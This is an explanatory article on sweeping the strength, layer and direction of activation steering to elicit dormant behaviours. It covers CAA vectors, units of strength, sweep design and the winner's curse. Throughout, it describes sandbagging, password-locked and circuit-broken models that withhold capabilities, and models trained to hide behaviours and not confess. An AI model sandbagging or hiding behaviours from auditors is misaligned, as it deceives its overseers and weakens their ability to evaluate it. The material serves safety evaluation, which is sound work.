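# Sweeping the strength, layer and direction of activation steering to elicit dormant behaviours in language models

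## What is a dose-response map of activation steering?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Safety evaluators use the technique to look for behaviours that a model has but does not ordinarily show. What they find depends heavily on the vector's strength and direction, and on the layer of the network where they add it. A dose-response map records the model's behaviour and the quality of its text over many combinations of those settings.

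### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models that Raj (2026) steered in *How Far Can You Steer?*, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

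The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, while the stream itself does no processing. At any depth, the stream is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

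This additive design makes steering possible. An evaluator can add a vector to the sum between two layers, just as a layer adds its own output, and the vector becomes part of the input to every later layer.

### Building the vector and adding it

The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition, or CAA. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from multiple-choice questions with two possible answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that shows its opposite. The behaviour might be sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They run every question through the model twice, once with each answer letter at the end, and record the residual stream at that letter in one chosen layer. The two versions differ in a single token, so subtracting one recording from the other cancels most of what they share,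 such as topic and phrasing. Averaging over many questions removes much of the remaining noise:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right) = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the two recordings for question $i$, and the steering vector $v$ is the mean of the positive ones minus the mean of the negative ones. To steer, the evaluator adds a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream at the chosen layer, at every token position after the user's prompt:

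$$h \;\leftarrow\; h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the coefficient. A positive coefficient pushes toward the behaviour, a negative one pushes away from it, and zero leaves the model alone. Shrink the stream to two numbers for illustration: if the positive recordings average (3, 1) and the negative ones (1, 2), then $v$ is (2, −1), and a coefficient of 3 moves a state of (5, 5) to (11, 2). Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the length of the push without changing where it points. (The same coefficient means different things for vectors of different lengths, and *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports vectors for one model that differ in length by a factor of two.)

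In an example from Panickssery and colleagues, a user tells Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert at every meal. The model calls this a great idea when the sycophancy vector is added at layer 13 with a coefficient of 2, and declines to recommend the diet when the coefficient is −2.

The method dates back to 2023, when Turner, Thiergart and colleagues published *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They built each vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and scaled it with an injection coefficient. They also swept the injection layer of GPT-2-XL and found that a vector about weddings worked best at layer 6. Panickssery and colleagues (2024, usually cited as Rimsky et al.) used large sets of pairs instead and swept every layer of two Llama 2 models at coefficients of −1 and 1. The effects were strongest around layers 13 to 15. Both sweeps are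 coarse by current standards and were run on models that have since been replaced by newer ones.

### Dormant behaviours

A dormant behaviour is a capability or tendency that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Capabilities and tendencies need to be treated separately, because evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

For capabilities, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers useful informal definitions. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt that itself provides the capability does not count as reasonable. For example, a model that translates French words only when the prompt includes a French–English dictionary has not shown that it knows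 French. A capability that the model possesses is hidden from a person, such as an auditor, who does not know which prompt brings it out. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model withholds a capability by strategically doing worse on a test than it could.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, including biases, personality-like traits and values. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes these from capabilities, which are what a system can do rather than what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write a manipulative message but almost never write one. Its tendency to write such messages is unexpressed if it would appear only in situations that ordinary prompts do not create.

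Evaluators also score the two differently. They can usually check a withheld capability against an answer key, and more correct answers mean more capability. A tendency has no answer key, so they have to count how often the behaviour occurs, and that count depends on which situations they chose.

### Model organisms and their locks

Nobody knows beforehand whether an ordinary model has a hidden behaviour, so if steering finds none, researchers can't tell from that result alone whether the model has none or the method failed. They get around this by using model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known hidden behaviour. The essay *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued for such "in vitro demonstrations" of dangerous failures, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, compared the work to studying a disease in mice.

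The best-known model organism for withheld capabilities is the password-locked model. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker one when it does not. The evaluator then tries to recover the strong performance without the password. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) uses a cruder version that answers correctly with the password and wrongly without it.

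A circuit-broken model extends the password lock from the model's answers to its internal states. Tan, Le and Williams-King train a password-locked model further so that, whenever the password is absent, each layer in a middle band pushes the residual stream away from the state it would otherwise have had. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes the hope that this makes the model organism harder to unlock. It is an obvious hard case for steering, since after a vector is added at one layer, the next may reroute the residual stream again.

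Model organisms also exist for tendencies. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They then trained the models not to confess when asked. The tools they gave to an automated investigator included steering vectors.

Model organisms have an important weakness as stand-ins for models that nobody locked on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that hidden capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag because of goals they developed in training or their own reasoning in context. A method that works on a password-locked model, where the hidden behaviour is known, may therefore still fail on a model that sandbags for these other reasons.

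For a locked capability, the usual score is recovery, the share of the gap between locked and honest accuracy that an intervention closes:

$$R = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - \text{locked accuracy}}{\text{honest accuracy} - \text{locked accuracy}}$$

$R$ is 0 if steering changed nothing and 1 if it closed the whole gap. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, trained a small model to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt looked like an evaluation. The model scored 0.04 when the prompt looked like an evaluation and 0.85 when it didn't. If steering raised the score of 0.04 to 0.64, $R$ would be (0.64 − 0.04) / (0.85 − 0.04) = 0.60 / 0.81, or about 0.74.

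Low values of $R$ can be misleading. An accuracy of 0.04 is far below chance, because the model is avoiding the right answers. If the questions have four options and steering only makes the model guess at random, accuracy rises to 0.25 and $R$ to 0.26, even though no knowledge has been recovered. The formula doesn't apply directly to tendencies, so evaluators instead report the share of responses that show the behaviour, or behaviour rate.

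### From a dose-response curve to a map

The term "dose-response" comes from pharmacology and toxicology, where researchers plot a substance's effect against the amount given. Many drugs do nothing in a small dose, help in a moderate one and poison in a large one. Steering often follows a similar pattern as its strength increases, and steering research also uses the term. For example, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) includes "dose-response curves" for vectors tied to moral concerns such as care and loyalty.

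*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports a small dose-response curve for Qwen-3B, steered toward acknowledging what a user had shared instead of offering feedback on it. On 60 messages that called for acknowledgement, the rate of suitable replies was 0.65 without steering, 0.82 at a coefficient of 0.5 and 0.98 at 1.0. At 1.5 the text became incoherent, and the paper excluded that setting. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, saw a similar pattern over 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. As the coefficient increased, expression of the trait typically rose, peaked at a low to moderate value and then fell, while a judge model's coherence scores dropped throughout. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, say more generally that the intended behaviour never emerges if steering is too weak, and that the model's performance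 collapses if it is too strong.

A dose-response curve varies only the steering strength, for one vector at one layer, while a map also varies the layer and the direction. The evaluator repeats the curve at different layers. Directions have no natural order, so the evaluator works from a list of candidates, such as a CAA vector, another CAA vector from different questions, and perhaps a random vector for comparison. Each candidate gets its own grid of layers and coefficients. Raj tests nine coefficients from −2 to 2, and doing so at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would fill 288 cells for a single direction. One combination of direction, layer and coefficient is called an operating point.

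Every cell needs at least two measurements, one for the behaviour and one for the quality of the text. The grid below uses invented figures for a single direction in an imaginary 32-layer model. The first figure in each cell is the behaviour rate and the second is coherence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without steering, the model has a behaviour rate of 4% and a coherence of 95.

| Layer (invented data) | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 |
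|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4% / 94 | 7% / 88 | 12% / 51 | 2% / 8 |
| 14 | 9% / 94 | 46% / 91 | 71% / 83 | 23% / 19 |
| 26 | 4% / 95 | 5% / 94 | 9% / 90 | 15% / 62 |

At α = 1, steering has almost no effect at any layer. The useful range is α = 2 to 4 at layer 14, where the behaviour becomes common and the text still reads well. At α = 8, the same layer produces broken text, and the behaviour rate falls from 71% to 23%, probably because most replies are too incoherent to show any behaviour (the coherence score is 19). At layer 6, the text breaks down before the behaviour clearly appears, and at layer 26, steering hardly changes the behaviour until the text starts to degrade.

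An evaluator who had tried only layer 26, or only α = 1, would have reported that the model does not have the behaviour, which is why it is useful in practice to map many settings instead of testing one.

The map alone does not explain the 71%, though. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%, but this is not evidence of a dormant tendency to write about weddings, because the vector supplied the topic. When steering makes a password-locked model answer new science questions correctly, the vector cannot be supplying the individual answers, because the evaluator adds the same vector for every question. It is harder to tell whether a harmful tendency was already in the model, because a vector built from examples of threats might make almost any model produce threats.

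Greenblatt and colleagues' rule about prompts seems to apply to steering too. An intervention that supplies a behaviour is no evidence that the model already had it. Anyone can read a prompt and see that it contains a dictionary, but it is harder to tell what a steering vector of 4,096 numbers supplies. Evaluators therefore need separate tests for artefacts to determine whether steering uncovered or produced the dormant behaviour in each cell where it appears.

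## In what units should steering strength be measured?

A coefficient alone is a poor measure of steering strength, because its effect also depends on the lengths of the steering vector and the residual stream activation it is added to. (A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Adding a vector of length 10 is a large change to an activation of length 50 but a small one to an activation of length 500.

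Both lengths vary widely in practice. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a residual-stream length of about 75 at layer 22 of a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 188 two layers later. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used coefficients of 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model. This gap seems more likely to come from a difference in scale between the two residual streams than from different conventions for the length of the vectors, which the paper gives as the main explanation. The paper's formula divides each vector by its own length before applying the coefficient, so the vectors added to Gemma were much longer than those added to Llama.

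Bare coefficients can also create false trends. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters toward concepts such as Paris. With a fixed coefficient and layer, the effect grew steadily with model size, which suggested that larger models were easier to steer. But the same coefficient added a vector whose length ranged from 12% to 27% of the stream's, with no clear relation to model size. When they scaled the vector to the stream and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, steering still worked at every size, but the trend was no longer statistically significant. The trend depended on the units, on how they scored the effect, and on the fixed layer and strength, and correcting any one of the three removed it.

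### Relative strength

The simplest remedy is to divide the length of the push by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. The result is the relative strength, η:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{r} = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v \rVert}{r}$$

Here $r$ is the average length of the unsteered stream at the chosen layer. With α = 2, a vector of length 5 gives η = 10 / 50 = 0.20 at a layer where $r$ = 50, and η = 10 / 100 = 0.10 at a layer where $r$ = 100. Doubling α to 4 brings η back to 0.20 at the second layer. Since η has no sign, the evaluator has to report separately whether the push was toward the behaviour or away from it.

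Raj used η to compare layers and models, and found that it tracks damage fairly well. Across 56 steered settings in four models, larger values of η went with worse prediction of ordinary Wikipedia text, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly).

The typical activation length depends on which tokens the evaluator averages over. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how length varies across tokens in seven models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the standard deviation of the length was 12.5% of the mean for generated tokens but 140% for all prompt tokens, largely because the activation at the first token of a prompt can be far longer than the rest. Including those first tokens raises $r$ and makes every η look smaller. CAA adds its vector after the prompt, so generated tokens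 are the better basis. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids the choice by scaling each push to the length of the activation that receives it. A strength of 0.3 then means 30% of that activation's length, in any layer or model.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) argues for measuring steering strength against the natural length of the contrast vector instead. In its vision-language model, the stream had a length of about 244 to 391 at the candidate layers, while the vectors separating emotional from neutral examples had lengths of 33 to 59. A push as long as the stream (η = 1) would be about seven times the contrast in the data, and the paper expected it to produce degenerate text. This is a good reason to avoid η = 1, but η still works as a unit, since one contrast length in that model is an η of about 0.14. Reporting the push in both units is useful because the contrast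 length shows whether it exceeds the differences that the model itself produces between examples.

But equal η does not guarantee an equal effect. Raj steered four models at seven depths with η fixed at 0.20, and measured how much the vector for one behaviour changed the model's answers about another. The average change in probability was about 0.036 near 42% of the way through the model and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. The effect also seems to vary by layer in *Look Before You Steer*. Its coefficients scale with the stream's length, so the same coefficient should give the same η at layers 22 and 24, yet steering made the text collapse at layer 24. Wu and colleagues also caution that scaling by length "does not guarantee equal functional dose".

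### Off-target KL

Another option is to measure how much steering disturbs the model's output. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. To calculate off-target KL, written κ, the evaluator runs the model with and without steering on prompts unrelated to the behaviour, and averages the divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

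$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\;\|\;p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

For example, if a model gives two tokens a 50% probability each and steering shifts them to 71% and 29%, the divergence for that choice is about 0.10. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) kept κ between 0.09 and 0.11 for every direction in its audit of whether steering effects are specific to the intended concept.

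For small doses, κ follows a simple formula:

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^{2}\,v^{\top} F v$$

Here $c$ is the coefficient, $v$ is a steering vector scaled to length 1, and $F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to small changes in the activation. The number $v^{\top}Fv$ is the sensitivity along $v$, also called the curvature. The coefficient is squared because κ is at its minimum, zero, when there is no steering. Near that minimum, doubling the coefficient roughly quadruples κ, and κ rises faster in directions with higher curvature.

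If κ = 0.10 at c = 4 for one direction, the curvature is 2 × 0.10 / 4² = 0.0125. A direction with four times the curvature, 0.05, needs only c = 2 to reach the same κ, since ½ × 2² × 0.05 = 0.10. At c = 4, its κ would be about 0.40, even though the two pushes have the same length.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains such differences. Later layers amplify a change made at a middle layer in some directions and shrink it in others. The model then assigns most of the probability to a few plausible tokens, so many changes hardly affect the prediction. The paper calculates the prediction's sensitivity, combining both effects, by carrying the Fisher information of the output back through the later layers. In GPT-2 Small, the sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 18 directions out of 768 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In two 8B models, it was concentrated in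 only three to six out of 4,096, according to an approximation that kept the 50 most sensitive directions.

A long vector can therefore leave the output almost unchanged if it mostly avoids those few directions. When evaluators compare a CAA vector with a random one of the same length, the random vector may disturb the model much less because its length is spread over thousands of directions. Matching κ rather than length makes the comparison fairer.

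At small doses, the behaviour score changes in proportion to $c$ while κ grows with $c^2$, so doubling the behavioural effect quadruples the disturbance elsewhere.

The formula becomes unreliable at larger doses. When Wang and colleagues tested it on small artificial models, typical steps were between 82 and 1,183 times longer than the distance over which they could guarantee its accuracy. That guarantee is conservative, but measuring κ is still safer than calculating it. Luo and colleagues search for the coefficient that produces the target κ on neutral prompts, without looking at the behaviour scores. Raj worked similarly with random directions and found a match in 94.7% of attempts, but in only 82.0% for Mistral 7B.

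A value of κ also depends on the prompts and the number of tokens used to measure it. Luo and colleagues measure it over 16 tokens of neutral text. Raj measures it only on the next token, using 48 prompts about the other behaviours in the study. Wang and colleagues use a different definition, removing the tokens for the steered concept (such as "run" and "runs") and comparing the probabilities of the rest. A κ of 0.10 is therefore not the same dose across these studies. Even within one study, a vector that pushes a model toward French might have little effect on its responses to arithmetic prompts but completely change its responses to prompts that ask for a story.

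### Angle and length

Adding a vector to an activation both turns the activation toward the steering direction and changes its length. Neither η nor κ separates these two effects. Aparin and Gaintseva separate them by recording the activation's length and its concept score γ, the cosine of the angle between the activation and the steering direction. A score of 0 means the two are perpendicular, and 1 means they point the same way.

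For example, take an activation of length 10 that is perpendicular to the steering direction, and add a vector of length 5. The activation's length grows to about 11.2 and γ rises from 0 to 0.45. If the activation had length 20, the same push would raise γ to only 0.24. For any activation that starts out perpendicular, with η measured against its own length,

$$\gamma = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{1+\eta^{2}}}, \qquad \frac{\text{new length}}{\text{old length}} = \sqrt{1+\eta^{2}}$$

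At η = 0.20, steering makes the activation only 2% longer, so its effect is almost entirely a change of direction. Reaching γ = 0.7 requires an η of about 0.98, which makes the activation 40% longer.

Aparin and Gaintseva first checked whether information about a concept lies in the direction of an activation or in its length. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a simple classifier identified the sentiment of a text with 92.5% accuracy from the original activations and 92.4% after they had rescaled every activation to the same length. Accuracy from the length alone was 53.4%, close to chance. Results were similar for the other models and concepts. This might suggest that steering should rotate activations without changing their length.

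To test this, they compared six steering methods on seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using directions for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity:

| Method | Change to each activation | Keeps the length? | Same γ for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Adds a fixed vector | No | No |
| CAA-r | Adds a fixed vector, then restores the length | Yes | No |
| CAA-m | Adds as much of the vector as the token needs to reach γ | No | Yes |
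| Spherical steering | Turns the activation until it reaches γ | Yes | Yes |
| Additive spherical steering | Turns the activation by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Spherical steering with norm scaling | Turns the activation until it reaches γ, then multiplies its length by a set factor | Only if the factor is 1 | Yes |

For the methods that do not fix γ for each token, they adjusted the strength until the average γ matched. They then measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Under spherical steering, perplexity was 1.7 times its unsteered value at γ = 0.3, 8 times at 0.5 and 152 times at 0.7. Making the activations 20% longer at the same angle reduced the increase at γ = 0.7 to 84 times. A model with 84 times its normal perplexity is still badly broken, so the gain at γ = 0.5, where perplexity fell from 8.0 to 6.2 times normal, is probably more relevant. Scores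 on the steered tasks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the length factors they tried.

CAA-m and spherical steering turn each activation to the same angle and differ only in the length they give it. At high γ, CAA-m usually had much lower perplexity and kept higher accuracy on 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Keeping the original length therefore does not always do less damage. How the turn is distributed over the tokens also matters. Restoring the length after ordinary CAA made little difference, and additive spherical steering had much higher perplexity than CAA-r at high strengths, even though both preserve length.

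Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for the other information a model needs to write fluently, but this remains a hypothesis. They steered only at 75% depth, later than any layer Raj selected (about 35% to 70%), so the balance between angle and length may differ at the layers evaluators usually choose.

### The coordinate

For a locked model, an evaluator can instead measure how far the activation has moved from its locked state toward its honest one. The coordinate of an activation $h$ along a direction $v$ of length 1 is $h^{\top}v$, the distance that the activation extends in that direction. If the average coordinate is $a$ when the model is locked and $b$ when it answers honestly, a fraction $m$ describes every position between them:

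$$\text{coordinate} = a + m\,(b - a)$$

The coordinate has its locked value at $m$ = 0 and its honest value at $m$ = 1. Le and colleagues measured these values as −28 and +68 in a password-locked Qwen2.5 1.5B, so the halfway point is +20. A coordinate of zero is 29% of the way from the locked value to the honest value, so it is not a neutral point in this model.

Le and colleagues use a method they call reference-grafting, which replaces the activation's existing coordinate with a chosen one. If two tokens have coordinates of −28 and −10, adding 96 along the direction moves them to 68 and 86, whereas a reference graft sets both to 68. The fraction $m$ therefore means the same thing for every token and makes it clear when a push has gone past the honest value. Measuring strength by $m$ is especially informative for password locks, where accuracy jumps at a threshold instead of rising steadily.

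The drawback is that this fraction requires knowing the model's honest activations. *Activation Flow* (2026) points out that an evaluator of a sandbagging model lacks these, even with the answer key. The fraction is also specific to one direction in one model, so $m$ = 1 may be a small push relative to the residual stream in one model and a large one in another.

### Which unit for which comparison

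η is the best default for comparing the same behaviour across layers or models, because it requires only a few length measurements. To compare different directions at the same layer, especially a CAA vector and a random one, evaluators should match off-target KL on the same prompts and over the same number of tokens. Angle and length together are best for comparing steering methods that handle length differently, and they are worth recording whenever η is much above 0.2. The fraction $m$ suits model organisms with a known honest state, where the aim is to find how far the activation must move to unlock the dormant behaviour. Evaluators should still report the bare coefficient, along with the vector's length, because both are needed to repeat an experiment.

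## How is a sweep run, and how is one setting chosen from it?

Measuring every combination of strength, layer and direction takes many runs, so evaluators usually start with a coarse scan, look more closely where the model responds, and then choose one setting to test properly. They need to choose carefully, because taking the highest-scoring setting favours settings that scored well by chance. Raj's sweep is a useful example because it uses separate data for choosing a setting and for testing it.

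### Raj's design

Raj steered four chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The seven target behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination (making up facts), corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems.

Raj divided the two-answer questions for each behaviour into three sets, used to build the vector, choose the layer and coefficient, and run the final test. Sycophancy had 900, 300 and 300 questions in these sets, while corrigibility had the fewest, with 204, 68 and 68. The forced-choice test uses the model's probabilities for the two given answers instead of free text. The behaviour score is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, after the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

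The sweep then has four steps:

1. Steer at every layer with α = 1 and α = −1, and find the layer where the two behaviour scores differ most.
2. Take the nine layers centred on that one and test nine coefficients at each, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. For each layer, add the largest gain toward the behaviour to the largest gain away from it, and keep the layer with the highest total.
3. At that layer, measure how much each coefficient harms the model's general capabilities. Discard those that exceed a fixed loss budget, and choose the remaining coefficient with the largest behavioural gain, once for positive coefficients and once for negative ones.
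4. Freeze the setting and test it on new questions. A failed test never leads to a second choice.

For a 32-layer model, a full grid with eight nonzero coefficients has 256 steered settings. The first two steps need only 118 of them, 64 for the scan and 54 for the closer look, which skips α = ±1 because the scan has already covered those values. The capability benchmarks, which total about 4,400 questions, have to be run at only one layer.

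*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) further reduces the compute needed by ranking the layers before any steering, based on how well each layer's activations separate the positive training examples from the negative ones. Steering at the top-ranked layer gave most of the improvement available at the layer where steering worked best.

These savings carry some risk when looking for dormant behaviours. A scan at α = ±1 can miss a layer that responds only at α = 2. Raj's layer score also counts both signs, so a layer can rank first mainly because steering there suppresses the behaviour. An evaluator who wants to elicit a behaviour should probably rank layers by the positive gain alone. The procedure also ignores capability when choosing the layer, so it can pass over a neighbouring layer where steering gives a slightly smaller gain but damages capability much less.

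### The capability-loss budget

Raj measured capability with three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene). A coefficient is allowed under a budget ε if

$$\min_{k}\ \mathrm{LCB}_{95}\left[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\right] \;\ge\; -\varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta A_k(\alpha)$ is the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$, and LCB is the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. Taking the minimum means that a coefficient must stay within the budget on all three benchmarks. Raj used budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Suppose steering lowers MMLU accuracy by 0.8 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 0.4, and does less harm to the other two. The coefficient fails the 1-point budget because the interval includes losses of up to 2 points, but it passes the 3-point budget.

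This rule is strict when the benchmarks are small. If a coefficient changes 4% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. But the lower end of the interval is more than 1 point below zero, so the coefficient fails the tightest budget. Raj acknowledges that the 1-point results are sensitive to sample size for this reason.

*LocUS* (2026) uses a simpler rule based on measured values. A setting is admissible if the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text is at most twice the unsteered model's and its MMLU accuracy is at least 99% of the unsteered model's. The admissible setting that performs best on the validation data is then evaluated on a separate test. Under this rule, a setting can pass because its MMLU score happened to come out high, and the limit on perplexity is generous.

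With either rule, the evaluator has to decide which capabilities to protect. Accuracy on general benchmarks is a sensible limit when the target is a tendency such as sycophancy. But if a model withholds its knowledge, those benchmarks may measure the capability that steering is meant to bring out, so the limit should be based on other tasks or on the coherence of the text.

### What survived the held-out test

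Four models, seven behaviours and two signs give 56 choices for each budget. Raj's rule was to set α = 0 if no nonzero coefficient was both allowed and useful. A nonzero setting passed if its behavioural gain on the test questions was reliably above zero and all three benchmarks stayed within the budget on new questions.

| Loss budget | Nonzero settings chosen, out of 56 | Survived both tests | Joint survival |
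|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The behavioural gains on the validation questions carried over almost fully to the test questions. The three budgets produced 109 different nonzero settings, whose validation and test gains had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.945. The average gain was 0.125 on validation and 0.124 on test, or about 12 percentage points of probability.

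Most of the failures were on capability. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings kept their behavioural effect, but only nine passed the capability test. Some of these failures are probably due to chance. The rule selects the largest gain within the budget, so it tends to pick coefficients close to the limit, and a coefficient that only just passed on one set of questions can easily fail on another. A 3-point budget leaves more room for this noise. Loosening the budget from 3 to 5 points added only three surviving settings.

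The number of settings that survived also differed by model. At 3 points, 12 of 14 survived in Qwen2.5 but only 8 of 14 in Mistral. At 1 point, the rule selected three nonzero settings for Llama 2, and none survived.

### Damage outside the protected benchmarks

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on tasks not used in the selection. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.63%.

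The GSM8K figure is uncertain because Raj used only 64 problems, so each answer changes the score by 1.6 points. Only 14 of the 56 conditions individually showed a reliable fall. Still, the average loss of ten points is far more than the budget allowed on the protected benchmarks. One likely reason is that the vector is added at every generated token, so small errors can build up over the many steps of a mathematics answer, whereas a multiple-choice answer depends on a single prediction.

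The same difference could affect the behaviour being steered. Raj had the models write free-form answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour. The judge was not told which model or setting had produced the answer.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
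| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose under positive steering and fell under negative steering. Refusal fell under negative steering but did not rise under positive steering. Hallucination rose slightly when Raj steered in either direction, which could mean that any steering of that strength makes the model a little less accurate. The differences for refusal and hallucination are small, and nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings. Even so, a forced-choice gain is weak evidence about what a model will write. *Sweep Less, Steer More* similarly reports that a geometric measure predicted steering success on individual multiple-choice questions but not in less curated settings.

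The scores also leave out some of the worst outputs. In 12 of the 288 sets of three answers, at least one answer was unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and Raj removed the whole set before judging. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, and seven of them came from the 24 prompts run with negative refusal steering, so 29% of the sets for that setting were removed.

### Why the best cell looks better than it is

Raj's behavioural gains barely shrank on new data, but this is not typical of searches for rare behaviours. Suppose an evaluator tests all 256 settings of a 32-layer model with 100 prompts each and counts how often a harmful behaviour appears. Suppose also that steering does nothing, and the true rate is 2% in every cell. The chance that a given cell shows six or more hits is

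$$P(X \ge 6) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{100}{k}\,0.02^{k}\,0.98^{100-k} \approx 0.0155$$

and 256 × 0.0155 is about 4. If the settings are independent, about four of them will therefore show at least three times the true rate by chance, and the probability that at least one does is 98%. The best cell will most often have seven hits. An evaluator who reports only that cell would say that steering raised the behaviour from 2% to 7%.

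In a real sweep the cells are correlated, because they share prompts and neighbouring settings produce similar text. The expected number of false alarms is still four, but they tend to cluster, so many sweeps would have none and a few would have a whole block of adjacent cells with high rates. Such a block may come from the same few prompts even when its layer and range of strengths are plausible, so agreement between neighbouring cells is weaker evidence than it seems.

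Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. A cell's score is its true rate plus some luck, so choosing the highest score favours lucky cells as well as those with high true rates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the effect when several settings are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal. In that case, the best of four settings overstates its true value by about 1.03 standard errors on average, and the best of 16 by about 1.77. Going from four settings to 16 therefore raises the overstatement by about 70%. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves it, because the standard error halves.

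Hu and Tang also measured the effect in Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored better. When the models used 16 questions for selection, their final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on new ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These experiments did not involve steering, but the selection problem is the same.

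Using the same prompts in every cell makes the winning cell's score less inflated. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compared eight configurations of one Qwen model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with a budget of 64 questions. The winner's score was 3.09 points too high when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, and 18.87 points too high when each answered its own eight. Much of the difference comes from having more questions per configuration. Sharing also helps because an easy set of questions raises every score instead of favouring one configuration.

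### Testing the winner on fresh prompts

A fresh test set removes the bias because the new prompts had no influence on the choice. In the example, the evaluator would run the best cell, unchanged, on 100 new prompts. If steering had no effect, the expected number of hits would be two, whatever the cell scored before, and the chance of six or more would be back to about 1.5%. If steering had raised the rate to 10%, the cell would produce six or more hits about 94% of the time.

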